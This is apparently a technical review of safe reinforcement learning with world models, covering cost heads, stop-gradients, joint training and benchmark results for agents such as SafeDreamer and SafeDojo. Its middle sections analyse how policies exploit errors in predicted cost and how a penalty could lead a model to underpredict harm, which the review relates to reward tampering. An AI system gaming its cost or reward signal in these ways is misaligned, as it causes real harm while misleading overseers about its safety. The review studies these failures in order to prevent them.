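Huang and colleagues compared the agents on five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. After 2 million steps, the policy trained in imagination earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with 94.3% lower cost.

LAMBDA was tuned for a cost budget of 25, but Huang and colleagues lowered it to 2 to match SafeDreamer's. The comparison therefore shows that SafeDreamer performs much better than LAMBDA when the budget is close to zero. Some of the improvement may come from SafeDreamer's better world model rather than its treatment of cost, because SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3 and LAMBDA builds on the first Dreamer.

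Reducing cost sometimes lowered reward only slightly. In a car-racing game with a cost for skidding, SafeDreamer scored 763 with a cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3 without constraints scored 775 with a cost of 580. On FormulaOne, a harder track with barriers, the cost fell from 56.4 to 0.43, but the reward also fell by about a fifth.

The ablations, which remove or change one part of the agent, suggest that the representation matters a great deal. When Huang and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss on PointGoal1, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. The cost loss still trained the encoder in that run, so the cost and reward signals alone were apparently not enough to build a good representation on this task. A larger code $z_t$ also lowered cost on PointGoal2.

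Another ablation changed the weight of unsafe steps in the cost loss. These steps are rare, and if only 1% of the recordings contain a violation, a head that always predicts zero is right 99% of the time. Weighting unsafe steps more heavily seemed to help reduce the cost, but Huang and colleagues recommend tuning the weight for each environment. LAMBDA also uses such a weight.

The weight also changes what the head predicts. If a state leads to a violation with probability $p$ and unsafe steps have weight $w$, the prediction that minimises the loss is

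$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $w = 10$, the head learns to predict 0.53 instead of 0.1. Part of the benefit could therefore come simply from overestimating cost, which makes the policy more careful. Under joint training, the weight also increases the cost loss's effect on the encoder at unsafe steps. The ablation does not separate these effects.

### SPOWL and the agents of 2026

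SafeDreamer's planner needs a fixed cost limit, which is hard to choose while the cost critic is still learning. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports that a low limit stopped the planner from exploring and a high one led to many violations. The paper's agent, SPOWL, instead compares plans with what its own policy would do. It averages the predicted reward and cost of several action sequences proposed by the policy. A plan qualifies only if its predicted reward is at least the average reward and its predicted cost is at most the average cost. The agent then uses its reward and cost critics to compare the plan's first action with the policy's action, and takes the policy's action if the plan's is worse by either measure.

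SPOWL also trains its encoder jointly and, unlike SafeDreamer, includes the cost critic's loss in the world-model loss. It has no decoder. The table gives reward after 5 million steps, with cost in brackets. TD-MPC2 is the unconstrained agent on which SPOWL is based.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 (1.5) | 12.0 (10.3) | 27.5 (52.3) |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 (4.8) | 5.2 (0) | 27.4 (179.0) |
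| PointPush1 | 18.7 (1.8) | 12.5 (7.3) | 20.8 (34.2) |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 (5.4) | 0.1 (0.3) | 33.4 (103.3) |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 (1.0) | 6.6 (0) | 34.8 (51.2) |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 (0.3) | 1.1 (0) | 27.9 (72.6) |

SPOWL earned far more reward than SafeDreamer. SafeDreamer had the lower cost on four of the six tasks, but on most of those it achieved very little. These tests used sensor readings instead of images, which may have put SafeDreamer at a disadvantage. In their own tests with sensor readings, Huang and colleagues calculated the cost from the reconstructed observation instead of using the cost head directly.

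The two teams also reached opposite conclusions about reconstruction. When Latyshev and colleagues added a decoder to SPOWL, safety did not improve and reward fell considerably. The difference in inputs may explain the disagreement. Sensor readings give the distances to obstacles directly, so the encoder has little to discard, whereas an obstacle in a camera image may be a few pixels among thousands.

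Of the agents from 2026, CA-MAMBA, by Shmueli and Shperberg, provides the clearest evidence that world models reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs. It controls teams in simulated StarCraft battles, where the cost is mainly the number of units lost. Shmueli and Shperberg tested it on 24 combinations of battle and cost limit. After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than two model-free constrained algorithms on 23 of them. The stronger of those two algorithms typically needed about 20 times as many steps to match both CA-MAMBA's cost and its share of battles won. However, CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 limits above zero and none of the zero limits. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies with safe reinforcement learning inside a world model that generates video.

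### How a policy exploits errors in predicted cost

A policy that trains on predictions benefits from any error that makes a dangerous action appear harmless. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the risks, gives the example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the latent state no longer represents the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner may choose that path, and the robot may not have time to stop.

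Prediction errors can cause this even if they average zero. Suppose a planner compares 500 action sequences that all have a true cost of 1, and the limit is 0.5. If the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 24 sequences will seem to be within the limit, and the planner will choose among those. Comparing more sequences makes this worse because there are more chances of a large error. Long training in imagination has a similar effect.

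*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is almost unavoidable in principle. It calls a model exploitable if some policy A scores higher than another policy B in the model but lower in the real environment. With finitely many states and actions, such a pair exists whenever the agent can choose freely among small variations of a policy. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly and trivial cases where every policy has the same value. The theorem is about reward, but the mathematics applies to any per-step number, including a cost. It doesn't establish whether the model will also be wrong about which policies stay within a cost budget.

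The same work shows how accurate a model must be to rule out large reversals. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If rewards or costs are between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed $\varepsilon$ in both the model and reality as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon / \delta}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ has to be below 1 in 10,000, which would be very hard to verify for a model that learns from camera images.

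Shmueli and Shperberg measured the errors in practice. They prove that the gap between real and imagined cost over $H$ steps is exactly

$$J_C - \hat J_C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big( B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t) \big)$$

$B_c$ is the cost head's error, and $B_V$ is the error in the remaining cost that comes from predicting the wrong next state. Both are averaged over the states the agent actually visits. In 17 of 18 runs, the real cost was higher than the imagined cost, by about a third in the two cases described in detail. In one of these, a StarCraft battle, the cost head's own error was less than 1% of the real cost. The agent can therefore underestimate the danger even when the cost head is accurate on recorded states, because the latent dynamics predict the wrong future states.

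One partial remedy is to set $\lambda$ from real costs. If the budget is 1 and the model underestimates cost by a third, a $\lambda$ that follows the imagined cost, as it does for SafeDreamer's trained policy, stops rising when the imagined cost is 1 and the real cost is 1.5, whereas one that follows the real cost keeps rising. Hogewind and colleagues adopted this rule after finding that errors in their cost critic kept the agent from learning a safe policy. CA-MAMBA also uses it, but Shmueli and Shperberg found only a small difference in the one battle where they compared the two rules. The agents lost an average of 2.05 units with real costs and 2.49 with imagined ones, over three runs each. A fixed weight of 1 did slightly better than either, at 1.75, while a weight of 5 made the agents avoid combat and lose every battle.

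Pessimism deals with the errors more directly, but it works only if the models' predictions differ where they are wrong. LAMBDA assumes that the true environment is among the plausible models. Its five models all learn from the same recordings. If these contain no cyclists, all five may predict a cost of 0 for the cycle lane, and taking the highest prediction would not correct the error.

Too much pessimism also interferes with learning. Latyshev and colleagues tried different ways of combining estimates from several cost critics into training targets. Taking the highest estimate exaggerated the cost and produced worse policies, while taking the lowest led to dangerous violations, so they used the average. SPOWL can still violate constraints early in training.

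Others try to justify the size of the safety margin. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) extends a proof of safe exploration to costs the agent must learn, by adding a pessimistic term to the predicted cost. The proof requires calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the model's error estimates are reliable. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans in the latent space of a world model and gives probabilistic guarantees using conformal prediction, which sets error bounds from the errors on separate calibration data. Shmueli and Shperberg also derived a margin for CA-MAMBA, but found it useless in practice. If the average error in the next-state distribution is above 0.16, the margin is larger than the biggest gap any model could produce, and they could not show from their data that the error was below this threshold.

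Real experience corrects some of these mistakes. When the policy exploits an error and causes a real violation, the recording goes into the replay buffer and the cost head can learn from it. But this works only if the head can distinguish the dangerous action from a safe one. If it predicts the same future cost for both, the cost advantage of each is zero, and increasing $\lambda$ has no effect. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem in which $\lambda$ grows without limit and the policy stays unsafe. Giving unsafe steps more weight cannot help such a head either if the encoder has already discarded the detail that separates the two actions.

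## What a stop-gradient does to the cost loss

Designers can use a stop-gradient to keep the cost loss from changing the encoder, so that the loss trains only the cost head.

### The operation and the two gradients

The stop-gradient, written sg, returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero:

$$\text{sg}(x) = x, \qquad \frac{d\,\text{sg}(x)}{dx} = 0$$

No ordinary function has both properties, because a function that returns its input has a derivative of 1. The stop-gradient is an instruction to backpropagation to treat $x$ as a constant. For example, at $x = 3$, both $x \cdot x$ and $x \cdot \text{sg}(x)$ equal 9, but backpropagation computes a slope of 6 for the first and 3 for the second.

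Let $\phi$ be the encoder's weights and $\psi$ the cost head's weights. The latent state is $z$, the predicted cost is $\hat c$ and the cost loss is $\ell$. All the other losses together make up the world-model loss $L_{\text{wm}}$. With a weight $\beta$ on the cost loss, joint training gives these gradients:

$$\nabla_\phi L = \nabla_\phi L_{\text{wm}} + \beta \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}, \qquad \nabla_\psi L = \beta\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \psi}$$

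A detached cost head takes $\text{sg}(z)$ as its input instead of $z$. This removes the second term of the encoder's gradient and leaves the head's gradient as it was:

$$\nabla_\phi L = \nabla_\phi L_{\text{wm}}, \qquad \nabla_\psi L = \beta\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \psi}$$

In code, the difference is one line:

```
z = encoder(observation)
loss = world_model_loss(z)

features = stop_gradient(z) if detach else z
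loss = loss + beta * cost_loss(cost_head(features), cost)

update(all_weights, gradient(loss))
```

The stop-gradient belongs on the cost head's input, because putting it on the output would also keep the head from learning. In Dreamer-style models, detaching only the code for the current image still lets the cost gradient reach the encoder through the memory, which depends on codes the encoder produced at earlier steps.

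A mistake of this kind is easy to miss because a stop-gradient doesn't change the forward pass, so the loss at that step is the same. A simple test is to compute the gradient of the cost loss alone with respect to the encoder's weights. If the head is detached, every entry is zero.

Designers can also let part of the gradient through. The expression $kz + (1-k)\,\text{sg}(z)$ equals $z$, but its derivative with respect to $z$ is $k$. Setting $k = 1$ gives joint training, and setting $k = 0$ gives a detached head.

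### A worked example

Take an encoder with one weight $w$ and an observation $o = 1$, so the latent state is $z = w \cdot o$. The world-model loss is $\tfrac12(z-1)^2$. The cost head predicts $v \cdot z$ and the true cost is 0, so the cost loss is $\tfrac12(vz)^2$. At the start $w = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, which makes the predicted cost 1. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{wm}}}{\partial w} = z - 1 = -0.5, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = (vz)\,v = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = (vz)\,z = 0.5$$

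Under joint training, the encoder's gradient is $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$, so the update lowers $w$. With a detached head, the encoder's gradient is $-0.5$, so the update raises $w$. The head's own gradient is 0.5 in both cases. If a quarter of the cost gradient reaches the encoder ($k = 0.25$), the two losses' gradients cancel and $w$ does not change.

The table follows both versions for seven updates with a learning rate of 0.1.

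| | Start | Joint, 1 update | Detached, 1 update | Joint, 7 updates | Detached, 7 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weight $w$ | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Head weight $v$ | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| Predicted cost (true cost 0) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.07 | 0.41 | 1.14 |
| World-model loss | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.101 | 0.303 | 0.029 |

Joint training improves the cost prediction quickly but damages the rest of the world model. Detaching the cost head lets the rest of the model improve, but the cost prediction gets worse at first. This happens even though $v$ moves in the right direction, because the latent state it multiplies is growing. The sum of the two losses rises from 0.625 to 0.676 in the first update. Gradient descent on that sum could not increase it with small steps, but training with a detached head doesn't follow the sum's gradient.

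With enough updates, both versions end at $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, where both losses are zero. In joint training, $w$ first has to rise back from 0.22 as $v$ shrinks. The conflict is temporary because the head can reach the right answer without changes to the encoder. The head could not do this if the encoder had discarded information it needed.

### Four ways to train a cost predictor

A detached head is one of several ways to protect the encoder from the cost loss.

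| Arrangement | What the cost loss changes | When the head learns |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Encoder and cost head | Together with the world model |
| Detached cost head | Cost head | Together with the world model |
| Head fitted later | Cost head | After the world model is frozen |
| Separate safety encoder | Second encoder and its cost head | Either |

A detached head has to keep adjusting to an encoder that is still changing, as in the worked example, while a head fitted later can converge because its input is fixed. But the later head becomes inaccurate if the world model resumes training. Suppose a head with $v = 2$ correctly predicts a cost of 1 when $w = 0.5$. If more training moves $w$ to 1, the same head predicts 2 for the same scene. Fitting the head later therefore suits agents that train their world model once, from a fixed set of recordings.

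Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used it for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A formula for "spilled" is hard to write, but people can easily label images of a spill, so they trained a classifier to output a positive number $\ell_\mu(z)$ for safe latent states and a negative one for failures. With a margin $\delta$, its loss is the average of $\max(0, \delta - \ell_\mu(z))$ over the safe examples plus the average of $\max(0, \delta + \ell_\mu(z))$ over the failures. They then used the world model's imagination to find states from which a spill was unavoidable, and a safety filter took over before the robot reached them.

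For the robot arm, they fitted the classifier after training the world model, but in a simulated driving task they trained the two together. This may still not be joint training in the table's sense, because a detached head also learns alongside the world model. Their formula treats only the classifier's weights $\mu$ as variables, which fits a detached head, but papers often leave shared weights out of such formulas.

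A separate safety encoder can keep details that the main encoder discards, without changing the main encoder. It needs extra memory and computation. In imagination, the safety encoder can only use what the world model generates, such as reconstructed images or latent states.

### How cost still affects the encoder

An agent with a detached cost head is still trained to avoid cost. The head predicts a cost for every imagined step, and the policy's objective includes a penalty of $\lambda$ times that cost. The stop-gradient only prevents the head's prediction errors from affecting the encoder.

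Cost also affects the encoder through the training data. Suppose the delivery robot starts by taking the busy pavement on half of its trips, and the penalty gradually reduces this to a quarter. New recordings then contain half as many trips through crowds. The encoder trains on the replay buffer, so over time it trains on fewer examples of pedestrians, even though no gradient from the cost loss reaches it.

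In some agents, such as SPOWL, the cost critic's loss also trains the encoder. In a reimplementation of DreamerV3's world-model loss, the code by default detaches the latent states that it passes to other parts of the agent. The PyTorch documentation describes a switch to turn this off when a value loss on recorded experience has to train the representation. If the cost head is detached but the cost critic is not, the encoder still learns from cost.

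The cost loss can also affect the encoder through gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks very large updates. A code example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the combined length of all the world model's gradients to 10. Suppose a detached cost head has a gradient of 20 and the encoder has a gradient of $-0.5$. Their combined length is about 20, so clipping halves both gradients. The encoder's gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to $-0.25$. Clipping the cost head's gradient separately prevents it from shrinking the encoder's.

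### SafeDojo's fixed video model

*SafeDojo* closes most of these routes by freezing both the world model and the data. It trains a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its world model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters that predicts the next camera frames from the proposed movements. For each of four task groups, *SafeDojo* fine-tunes this generator on a fixed set of 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions. The part that compresses the frames keeps its original weights during fine-tuning.

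SafeDojo gets its cost from a safety head with about 1 million parameters. The head takes the compressed recent frames and the next eight proposed actions, and predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. It has its own small encoder, trained on stored latent states and contact labels. SafeDojo therefore combines a head fitted later with a separate safety encoder. The encoder can pick out different features from the compressed frames, but it can't recover anything lost in compression.

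Policy training then repeats a loop. The policy generates 16 trajectories, the video model predicts the results, and separate networks score them for success and contact. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a budget of 0.2. The algorithm then updates the Lagrange multiplier and the policy. It has no step that updates the video model or the safety head, which implies that both stay fixed.

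SafeDojo was tested on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects around obstacles. With obstacles placed as in training, SafeDojo completed 53.25% of episodes without a collision, compared with 45% for the best baseline, a constrained method without a world model called SafeVLA. With obstacles in new places, the two were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On real robot arms, SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials safely and SafeVLA completed 18.

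On one simulated task, removing the safety head lowered the rate of safe success from 48% to 38%, so the head was useful even though the video model was never trained on its loss. The developers did not try joint training, so their results don't show which arrangement is better.

Freezing the model also has a disadvantage, because if the policy finds an action that the safety head wrongly predicts is harmless, no new recording corrects the mistake. SafeDojo limits the policy's chances of finding such actions by using only 20 to 100 policy updates. Even so, on the task used for these tests, the final policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, while the robot touched an obstacle in 28% of simulated test episodes. The two numbers measure different things, and SafeDojo warns that the predicted cost doesn't establish that the policy meets its constraint in use.

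### Other stop-gradients in the same agents

Most world-model agents contain several stop-gradients that serve different purposes, so finding one in an agent's code does not mean that its cost head is detached.

In Dreamer and SafeDreamer, the stop-gradients in the KL terms let designers set separate weights for changing the encoder's codes and changing the predictions of those codes. Both terms still train the world model, and neither involves cost.

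**In critic targets.** In the earlier example, a critic valued a street corner at 8 and the next doorstep at 10, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the target for the corner was 9. Critics usually treat this target as fixed:

$$L = \tfrac12 \big( V(s) - \text{sg}(r + \gamma V(s')) \big)^2$$

Without the stop-gradient, the same loss would raise the corner's value and lower the doorstep's, because either change reduces the difference. With a learning rate of 0.1, the doorstep would drop from 10 to 9.91 for no good reason. A cost critic could similarly reduce its error by lowering its estimate for a state just before a collision.

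**In policy updates.** Many algorithms make an action more likely in proportion to how well it turned out:

$$L = -\,\text{sg}(A)\, \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

The advantage $A$ acts as a fixed weight, and only the probability of the action has a gradient. SafeDreamer's policy loss also has stop-gradients around the predicted totals of reward and cost. The formula Huang and colleagues print has no factor linking these totals to the action probabilities, so only the entropy bonus would train the policy. DreamerV3 includes the factor $\ln \pi$, and SafeDreamer's actual training presumably does too.

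A reader could easily confuse these uses in the textbook's code example, which contains a stop-gradient but still uses joint training. The example holds the encoded next state fixed when it trains the latent dynamics. A few lines later, it adds half the cost loss to the world-model loss without a stop-gradient.

### If the penalty could change the world model

The cost loss and the policy's penalty both depend on the predicted cost. Minimising the cost loss makes predictions accurate, including predictions of serious harm, while minimising the penalty makes them low. Lower predictions are useful only if the policy has to change its behaviour to achieve them.

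Imagine that the delivery robot passes one person per step at speed $a$, and that the true cost of each pass equals the speed. The world model predicts a cost of $\hat c = v w a$, with $v = 2$ and $w = 0.5$, so its predictions are exactly right. The robot's speed is 1, and the penalty is $\lambda \hat c$ with $\lambda = 1$. Leaving the reward aside, the penalty has these slopes:

$$\frac{\partial (\lambda \hat c)}{\partial a} = vw = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial (\lambda \hat c)}{\partial w} = va = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial (\lambda \hat c)}{\partial v} = wa = 0.5$$

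If the update can change only the robot's speed, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the speed to 0.9, and both the predicted and the real cost fall to 0.9. If the update can also change the world model, $w$ falls to 0.3 and $v$ to 1.95. The predicted cost is then about 0.53, while the real cost is still 0.9. The penalty is most sensitive to changes in the encoder, so most of the drop in predicted cost comes from changing the model's predictions rather than from reducing the harm the robot causes.

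The cost loss would pull the predictions back towards the truth, but not all the way. If the model's weights minimise the sum of the two,

$$\tfrac12 (\hat c - c)^2 + \lambda \hat c,$$

the best prediction is $\hat c = c - \lambda$. With a true cost of 1, the model predicts 0.5 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0 when $\lambda = 1$. A Lagrange multiplier makes this worse, because each rise in $\lambda$ makes the model underestimate the cost by more.

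Detaching the cost head does not prevent this, because it stops the cost loss's gradient from reaching the world model, but not the penalty's. Joint training does not cause it either. The usual way to prevent it is to use the policy's loss to update only the policy's weights. Some agents backpropagate through an entire imagined trajectory to learn how an action affects later reward and cost. Their gradients pass through the world model to reach the policy, but the optimiser does not use them to update the world model's weights.

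This thought experiment is closely related to reward tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse agents that get more reward by interfering with the process that determines it. One of their solutions is for the agent to judge every possible future by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function. Holding the world model fixed during a policy update has a similar effect, since the policy has to do well according to the existing cost predictions.

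*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the idea. Designers mark some parts of the world, such as a user's opinions, as delicate and train the agent on an objective that leaves out any benefit from influencing them. Training then no longer favours influencing the delicate parts, but the agent may still affect them by accident. Blocking the gradient from the penalty to the world model likewise removes the benefit along one path but leaves side effects possible.

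The comparison is limited because in both papers the agent tampers through its actions, while in the thought experiment the optimiser changes the model directly. A stop-gradient doesn't affect actions, so the robot can still learn to exploit errors in its world model.

An optimiser can exploit a world model without access to its weights. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that adjusts both the actions and the intermediate states of a plan until they fit together. Tiny changes to a state could make the world model predict that the robot would reach its goal in one step, even from a state far from the goal. The planner therefore applies a stop-gradient to the states that enter the model and keeps the gradients for actions.

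Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable planning loss can ignore these state gradients entirely and still have only physically consistent plans as its minima. With the stop-gradient, plans tended to stay close to the current trajectory whether or not it led to the goal, so they added a loss that draws every predicted step towards the goal and occasionally ran a few steps with the full gradient. This planner raised success rates by up to 10% in less than half the computing time. The tasks had no cost signal, but a planner that minimises predicted cost this way could exploit the same weakness.

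### Gradient routing in Q-Barrier

Real agents can fall between the two extremes of the thought experiment. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) describes an agent that adapts to new tasks from recent experience without changing its parameters. A shield compares each possible action's predicted future cost with the remaining budget. If the cost exceeds the budget by 1, the shield multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and if the cost is within the budget, it leaves the weight unchanged.

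The agent has one shared encoder, followed by two small networks that produce separate versions of the latent state. The policy uses one version, and the latent dynamics and cost critics use the other. Kwon and colleagues call their training scheme asymmetric gradient routing, because different losses can change different parts:

- The world-model loss, which includes the errors of two cost heads, trains the shared encoder. This is joint training.
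- The critics' losses for reward and cost also train the encoder.
- Two alignment losses bring the policy's version of the latent state closer to the other version. Stop-gradients on the encoder's output and on the target ensure that these losses change only the policy's version.
- The policy's cost penalty trains the encoder through the policy's input, but not through the critic's input.

The last rule matters most for the thought experiment. The penalty depends on the latent state both through the action the policy chooses and through the critic's estimate of how dangerous that action is. Kwon and colleagues detach the latent state that the critic receives, so the penalty's gradient reaches the encoder only through the choice of action. The critic's predictions for the same action may still shift, because the critic uses the same encoder, but the penalty does not train the encoder to lower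 them.

After a short adaptation period, the shielded agent earned more reward than an unshielded agent of the same kind on four of five benchmarks, and its cost was equal or lower on all five. In a grid world with hidden hazards, removing the latent dynamics and the associated representation losses raised the average cost from 0.92 to 1.75 and lowered the reward from 0.90 to 0.77. Learning to predict what happens next therefore seems to help the cost critics. The test removed several losses at once, so it does not show how much the cost heads contributed or whether detaching them would have made a difference.

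### What published agents do

The best-known safe agents with world models, Safe SLAC from Hogewind and colleagues and SafeDreamer, do not detach the cost head.

| Agent or code | Does the cost loss train the world model's encoder? |
|---|---|
| Safe SLAC | Yes |
| SafeDreamer | Yes |
| SPOWL | Yes, and so does the cost critic's loss |
| CA-MAMBA | Yes |
| Q-Barrier | Yes, and so do the cost critics' loss and the policy's penalty |
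| Textbook example | Yes, with a weight of 0.5 |
| Latent safety filter, simulated car | Unclear |
| Latent safety filter, robot arm | No, the classifier is fitted later |
| SafeDojo | No, the safety head has its own encoder |

None of these clearly uses a detached cost head alongside a world model that is still learning. This is weak evidence that nobody does, because developers may leave a detail as small as a stop-gradient out of a paper. It does suggest that a detached head is a design option rather than standard practice.

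Dreamer-style code often has a setting called `grad_heads`, which lists the heads whose losses may train the encoder. Any other head receives the latent state through a stop-gradient, so leaving the cost head off the list is enough to detach it. For example, mazpie's code for GenRL, another agent with a world model, includes such a list and implements the stop-gradient with PyTorch's `detach` function.

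DreamerV3's developers must have had similar control over individual losses to run their gradient-blocking experiments. Huang and colleagues built SafeDreamer's code on DreamerV3 and put its options in a configuration file, so comparing joint training with a detached cost head should require little new programming. The training runs would take the most resources, since each version needs several seeds on each task.

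## Reasons to keep the cost loss out of the world model

Joint training lets the errors of a small cost head change a representation that the whole agent depends on. Rare and uneven cost labels could distort the shared features, and losses of different scale could interfere with each other. A world model trained without the cost loss should also be easier to reuse when the rules change, and features that reflect past costs may work poorly in new situations.

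The evidence for these arguments is mostly indirect. Researchers have measured the effects of blocking gradients from reward, planning and policy losses, but those experiments had no cost signal, so applying their results to cost is an inference.

### Rare and uneven cost labels

Suppose 1% of the delivery robot's recorded steps are unsafe, and its cost head has so far learned only to predict a probability of 0.01 for every step. With the usual loss for probabilities, the slope of the loss with respect to the head's output (before it becomes a probability) is the prediction minus the true cost. This is 0.01 at a safe step and −0.99 at an unsafe one, so each unsafe step affects the encoder's update 99 times as strongly as each safe step.

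In a SafeDreamer batch of 1,024 steps, about 10 would be unsafe for the delivery robot. If each close pass lasts four steps, those 10 steps come from only about three encounters, and roughly one batch in twenty has none. The strongest part of the cost gradient therefore depends on a few street scenes, and the encoder may start to emphasise incidental details of them. Giving unsafe steps ten times the weight makes the gradient from each one about nine times as large, even after the cost head has adjusted its predictions.

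However, the encoder may need gradients from the cost loss. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on recordings of 200 simulated control tasks. Its errors were concentrated in states that were rare in the recordings. An agent that avoids harm rarely visits unsafe states, so its world model probably represents them poorly. The cost loss is one of the few signals that could improve that representation.

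Changing the data may be a better remedy than blocking the gradient or increasing its weight. In Hansen and Wang's recordings, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Sampling all tasks equally improved the model's predictions and worked better than reweighting the loss. SafeDSR, an agent from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026), applies a similar idea to cost by drawing a tenth of its training samples in a way that favors rare costs.

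Oversampling an unsafe scene gives more weight to every loss on that scene, including image reconstruction. But it also makes the cost head overestimate how common violations are, as a larger weight on the cost loss does.

### Losses of different scale

Dreamer's image loss sums errors over every pixel and colour channel, whereas its reward loss measures the error in a single number. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reward loss in DreamerV2 was about a hundredth the size of the image loss. A cost loss also measures the error in a single number, so it may hardly affect the encoder at a weight of 1, but a very large weight could make it dominate the other losses.

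An experiment from 2020 is the best-known evidence that a world model can learn without gradients from a task signal. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* tested variants of DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games. Using a stop-gradient to keep the reward loss from changing the latent state raised scores on 15 games, lowered them on 22 and left them within 5% on 18, and the differences were generally small. Blocking the image loss instead raised scores on 3 games and lowered them on 51.

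The paper's preferred summary measure divides each score by the human world record, caps the result at 1 and averages over the games. The full agent scored 0.25, compared with 0.24 without reward gradients and 0.01 without image gradients. Blocking the reward loss therefore did no general harm. The average score relative to a professional gamer fell from 11.33 to 6.18 without reward gradients, but a few games on which the gamer did badly dominate that average.

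*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* interpreted this result as a sign that DreamerV2 learns generally useful features from images alone. But at the default weights, the experiment compared a very weak reward gradient with none, so it could not show whether a stronger one would help.

Ma and colleagues raised the weight of the reward loss from 1 to 10 and 100, without blocking any gradients, on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm pulls a lever, pulls a handle or hammers in a screw. The agents learned considerably faster. On the lever task, at the default weight of 1, the world model had wrongly learned that the lever moves whenever the arm does, so it predicted success even when the arm had failed to lift the lever. A weight of 100 corrected this. Training on reward without the image loss worked worse and gave very variable results.

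Ma and colleagues then built a method that sets the weights automatically. For each loss $L_i$, it learns a positive number $\sigma_i$ and minimises

$$\sum_i \Big( \frac{L_i}{\sigma_i} + \log(1+\sigma_i) \Big)$$

The weight on each loss is $1/\sigma_i$. The best weight is about 0.01 for a loss that averages 100 and about 9.5 for one that averages 0.01. The weighted losses are 0.99 and 0.095, so the ratio between them falls from 10,000 to about 10. Adding this weighting to Dreamer raised success rates or returns on visual robot tasks by 10% to 69%.

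If scale is the only problem, designers can correct it and keep the gradient, but this may work less well for cost than for reward. An average cost loss of 0.01 could come from a loss of 2.3 on one step in 230 and almost none on the others. A weight of 9.5 would raise each of those rare losses to about 22, so balancing the averages could make individual updates more erratic.

The importance of image gradients also depends on what else trains the encoder. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) modifies DreamerV3 so that the decoder reads the latent state through a stop-gradient, which prevents the image loss from training the encoder. The encoder instead learns from predictions of reward, value, the end of the episode and the agent's previous actions. MuDreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on a short Atari benchmark and was more robust when unrelated videos replaced the backgrounds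 of control tasks. It needed batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, to keep the latent state informative.

MuDreamer's results weaken the case for relying on images alone, because they show that several task-related losses together can train a good encoder. They also give some support to detached heads, since the decoder learned to reconstruct images accurately even though it had no influence on the encoder, which kept changing during training. Predicting a cost should be easier than reconstructing a whole image, provided the latent state contains the relevant details.

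### Interference from planning and policy losses

Even well-balanced losses can push shared weights in opposite directions. Two systems from 2026 provide more recent tests of whether blocking one of the gradients helps.

*ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving system to imitate expert drivers. An encoder turns a camera image into a latent state, and a predictor forecasts the latent state up to four seconds ahead. A planner uses the current state and the forecasts to choose a trajectory. The planning loss measures how far the chosen trajectory is from the expert's, and its gradient can reach the predictor, the encoder or both.

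In *SplatWAM*, Lu, Senthilkumar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-arm world model that represents a scene as 2,048 coloured blobs in three dimensions. They attached a policy to the same network and trained the two together. The policy loss measures how well the policy imitates recorded actions.

| Gradient blocked | System | Blocked from | Prediction quality: blocked | Prediction quality: not blocked | Task result: blocked | Task result: not blocked |
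|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | ForeDrive | Predictor | Nearly equal | Nearly equal | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| Planning | ForeDrive | Encoder | 0.838 | 0.759 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
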